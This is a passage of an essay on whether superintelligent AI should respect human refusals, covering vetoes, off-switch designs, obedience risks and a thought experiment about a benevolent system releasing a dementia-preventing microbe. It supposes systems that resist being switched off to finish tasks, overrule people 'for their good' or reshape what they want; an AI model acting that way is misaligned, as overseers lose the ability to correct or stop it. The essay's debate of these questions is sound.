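When stopping a bad action gains as much as stopping a good one loses, giving people a veto helps only if they are less likely than the system to be mistaken. This is why a surgeon doesn't give a lion a veto over its operation, and a superintelligence that cared only about results would have less and less reason to give people one as the capability gap grew. Designers who want people to keep the right to refuse must therefore make the system respect refusals even when it is confident the refusals are wrong.

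Wood would go further and build a superintelligence as a tool with no will of its own, which would not mind being switched off. He admits that a wish to keep running could arise anyway, because a system can't finish its task once it is off. He proposes a system that doesn't mind whether it finishes, but leaves open how to build one that is still useful.

Obedience is risky too. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that a system designed to comply with people in authority, even against its own judgement, is more likely to comply when they want something harmful. Letting people only stop a system is less dangerous than letting them command it, since they can't order it to build a weapon. But stopping a system can also do harm. If one official could switch off a system that ran the world's hospitals, other people would need protection from that official.

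Both Hinton's proposal and a reliable right of refusal require a way to give a superintelligence a lasting motive. If developers could give it a mother's concern for people, they could perhaps also give it respect for their decisions. The two motives would conflict when people rejected something that the system knew would help them. Giving priority to concern protects people from their own mistakes. But the system may also be mistaken about what is good for them, and if it can overrule them, they may be unable to correct the mistake later. Giving priority to their decisions protects them from this.

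### The price of saying no

Suppose everyone knows that a system is benevolent, and it offers to release a microbe into the world's water supplies. It promises that the microbe will prevent dementia, but nobody can follow its explanation of how. About 10 million people develop dementia every year. If overseers refuse everything they don't understand, they will have turned away the surgeon, and those people will get a disease they could have avoided.

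If people accept everything from a system they know to be benevolent, the dementia may disappear, but they will lose control. The next microbe might make people calmer or less attached to their own children because the system considers this good for them, and they will have no grounds for refusing it. They may also lose the ability to object, either because they no longer practise making such decisions or because the system has changed what they want.

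A trial on an island of volunteers would be a compromise. Knowing that the system is benevolent removes most of the worry that it is pretending, so the results would be good evidence. The volunteers could also discover effects that the system considered harmless but they did not. But if the microbe made them more contented, they might say they were delighted with it, so people outside the trial would have to compare them with how they were before. If the microbe worked, a ten-year trial would allow about 100 million cases of dementia that immediate release could have prevented.

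The lion can't wait for a trial, and some human emergencies would be equally urgent. People could prepare by agreeing in advance when the system may act without an explanation, much as patients leave instructions for a time when they can't speak. They might allow it only when delay would mean death and the action affected nobody who had not agreed. This rule would let the system save the patient who has hours to live, but it would rule out the microbe, because putting it into the world's water supplies would affect people who refused.
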